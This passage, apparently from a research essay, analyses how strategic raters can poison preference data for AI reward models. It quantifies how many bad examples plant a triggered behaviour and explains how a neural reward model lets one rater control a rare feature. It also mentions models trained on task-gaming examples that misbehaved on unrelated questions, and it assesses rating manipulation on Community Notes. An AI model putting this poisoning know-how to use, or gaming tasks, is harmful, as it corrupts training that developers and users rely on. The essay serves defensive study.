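where n_bad and n_clean are the numbers of bad and clean examples. The constants c and t measure how strongly the fit resists relying on the trigger and on the task, and q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the bad ones. With their illustrative values of c = 1,500 and t = 50, 5,000 bad examples alone give L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. With only 500 bad examples and the same clean data, L is 25%. Unrelated clean data (q = 0) has no effect.

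The experiments broadly agree. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the rate of German answers to zero, and it took about 500 bad lists among 100,000 clean ones to teach the behaviour. The models were small and learned from example answers, mostly through fine-tuning that changes few parameters. The German effect also disappeared under a simpler training algorithm. It is not known whether preference labels interact in the same way.

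### Where the 1/k reasoning breaks down

The 1/k limit on one report's effect holds when a developer averages raters' weights on a fixed list of features. Ordinary reward modelling instead fits one model to everyone's labels, and a neural model also learns its own features.

In a linear reward model, flipping a label pushes the weights along the difference in features between the two outputs. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* shows that this push doesn't depend on the current weights. In a neural model, the push does depend on them, and training can create a feature that is active only on a few raters' examples.

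Suppose 10,000 raters each label 50 comparisons, and one of them labels every comparison about a particular town. If the reward model's only features are detail and warmth, that rater has 0.01% of the weight. But a neural reward model can learn to recognise questions about the town, and only this rater's labels provide data on how to answer them, so k is effectively 1 for that feature.

Clarke and colleagues' regression model shows that a linear model with fixed features can also fail. Each bad example has more effect when clean examples help the fit separate the trigger from the task. This increase can't happen when a developer estimates each rater's weights separately and then averages them, because one rater's labels don't change how the developer interprets another's.

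Control over rare inputs doesn't necessarily make lying worthwhile. If utilities are between 0 and 1, controlling the answers to a share s of all questions can raise a rater's average utility by at most s. If one question in 10,000 is about the town, a type 1 rater, who cares about the model's overall behaviour, can gain at most 0.0001, which is no more than 1/k in this pool. This limit doesn't hold if the lie also changes answers to other questions, as sometimes happens in neural networks. In the misalignment experiment, examples of gaming simple tasks also affected answers to unrelated questions, although mainly under instructions like those in the bad examples.

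Some raters care mainly about rare inputs. A trader might profit from one false headline, or a seller from praise for one product. They are still strategic raters because they might stop if the gain were small enough, whereas a saboteur willing to accept any loss would continue. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses how an attacker who wants a particular behaviour could alter the data to produce it. The defence suggested earlier, a limit on how far one report can shift the model, would have to cover rare inputs too.

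### Community Notes and raters with an agenda

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, pools ratings from people who often have political motives. Contributors write notes on misleading posts, and others rate how helpful the notes are. A note appears only if it gets support from raters who usually disagree. After accounting for political leanings, the algorithm gives every rater equal influence over its estimate of a note's quality.

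Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose giving more influence to raters whose judgements track quality. They model rater i's rating of note j as

rᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + ρᵢβⱼ + γᵢδⱼ + noise

Here μ is the average rating, αᵢ is the rater's leniency, βⱼ is the note's quality and γᵢδⱼ is the political match between rater and note. The new term, ρᵢ, measures how strongly the rater responds to quality. The existing algorithm sets it to 1 for everyone. The method estimates each ρᵢ by comparing the rater's judgements with the quality estimates from all the ratings, so nobody has to supply correct answers.

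Goyal and colleagues tested the method on 45 million real ratings by 412,381 people. They simulated 100 groups of politically aligned raters, each giving the lowest rating to good notes from the other side. The table shows their results converted into the typical shift in a targeted note's quality score, in standard deviations.

| Raters per group | Attackers in total | Shift with equal influence | Shift with the new method |
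|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 996 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 1,984 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 40 | 3,938 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 80 | 7,756 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

Goyal and colleagues report that the new method reduces the squared shift by 8% to 39%. The shift itself falls by 4% to 22%, so the method weakens these attacks without stopping them. The experiment tests the average influence of blocs in small pools. The attackers made up less than 2% of all raters, but a group of 80 could supply more than a quarter of the ratings on a note that previously had 200.

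The method detects cruder behaviour more easily. When 1,000 raters voted purely on politics, at random, or always "helpful", their average ρ fell to 0.48, while that of honest raters stayed at about 1. Raters can also distort the results by choosing which notes to rate. In simulations with 2,000 raters and 2,000 notes, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that the existing algorithm was highly accurate when everyone rated every note, but suppressed more of the helpful notes when raters preferred to rate notes that shared their bias.

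Goyal and colleagues don't claim that their method is strategyproof. A rater could judge many notes honestly to build up influence and then use it on a few targets, as a strategic rater could under Hao and Duan's accuracy-based weights. A large enough group could also shift the quality estimates, which the method uses to evaluate every rater.
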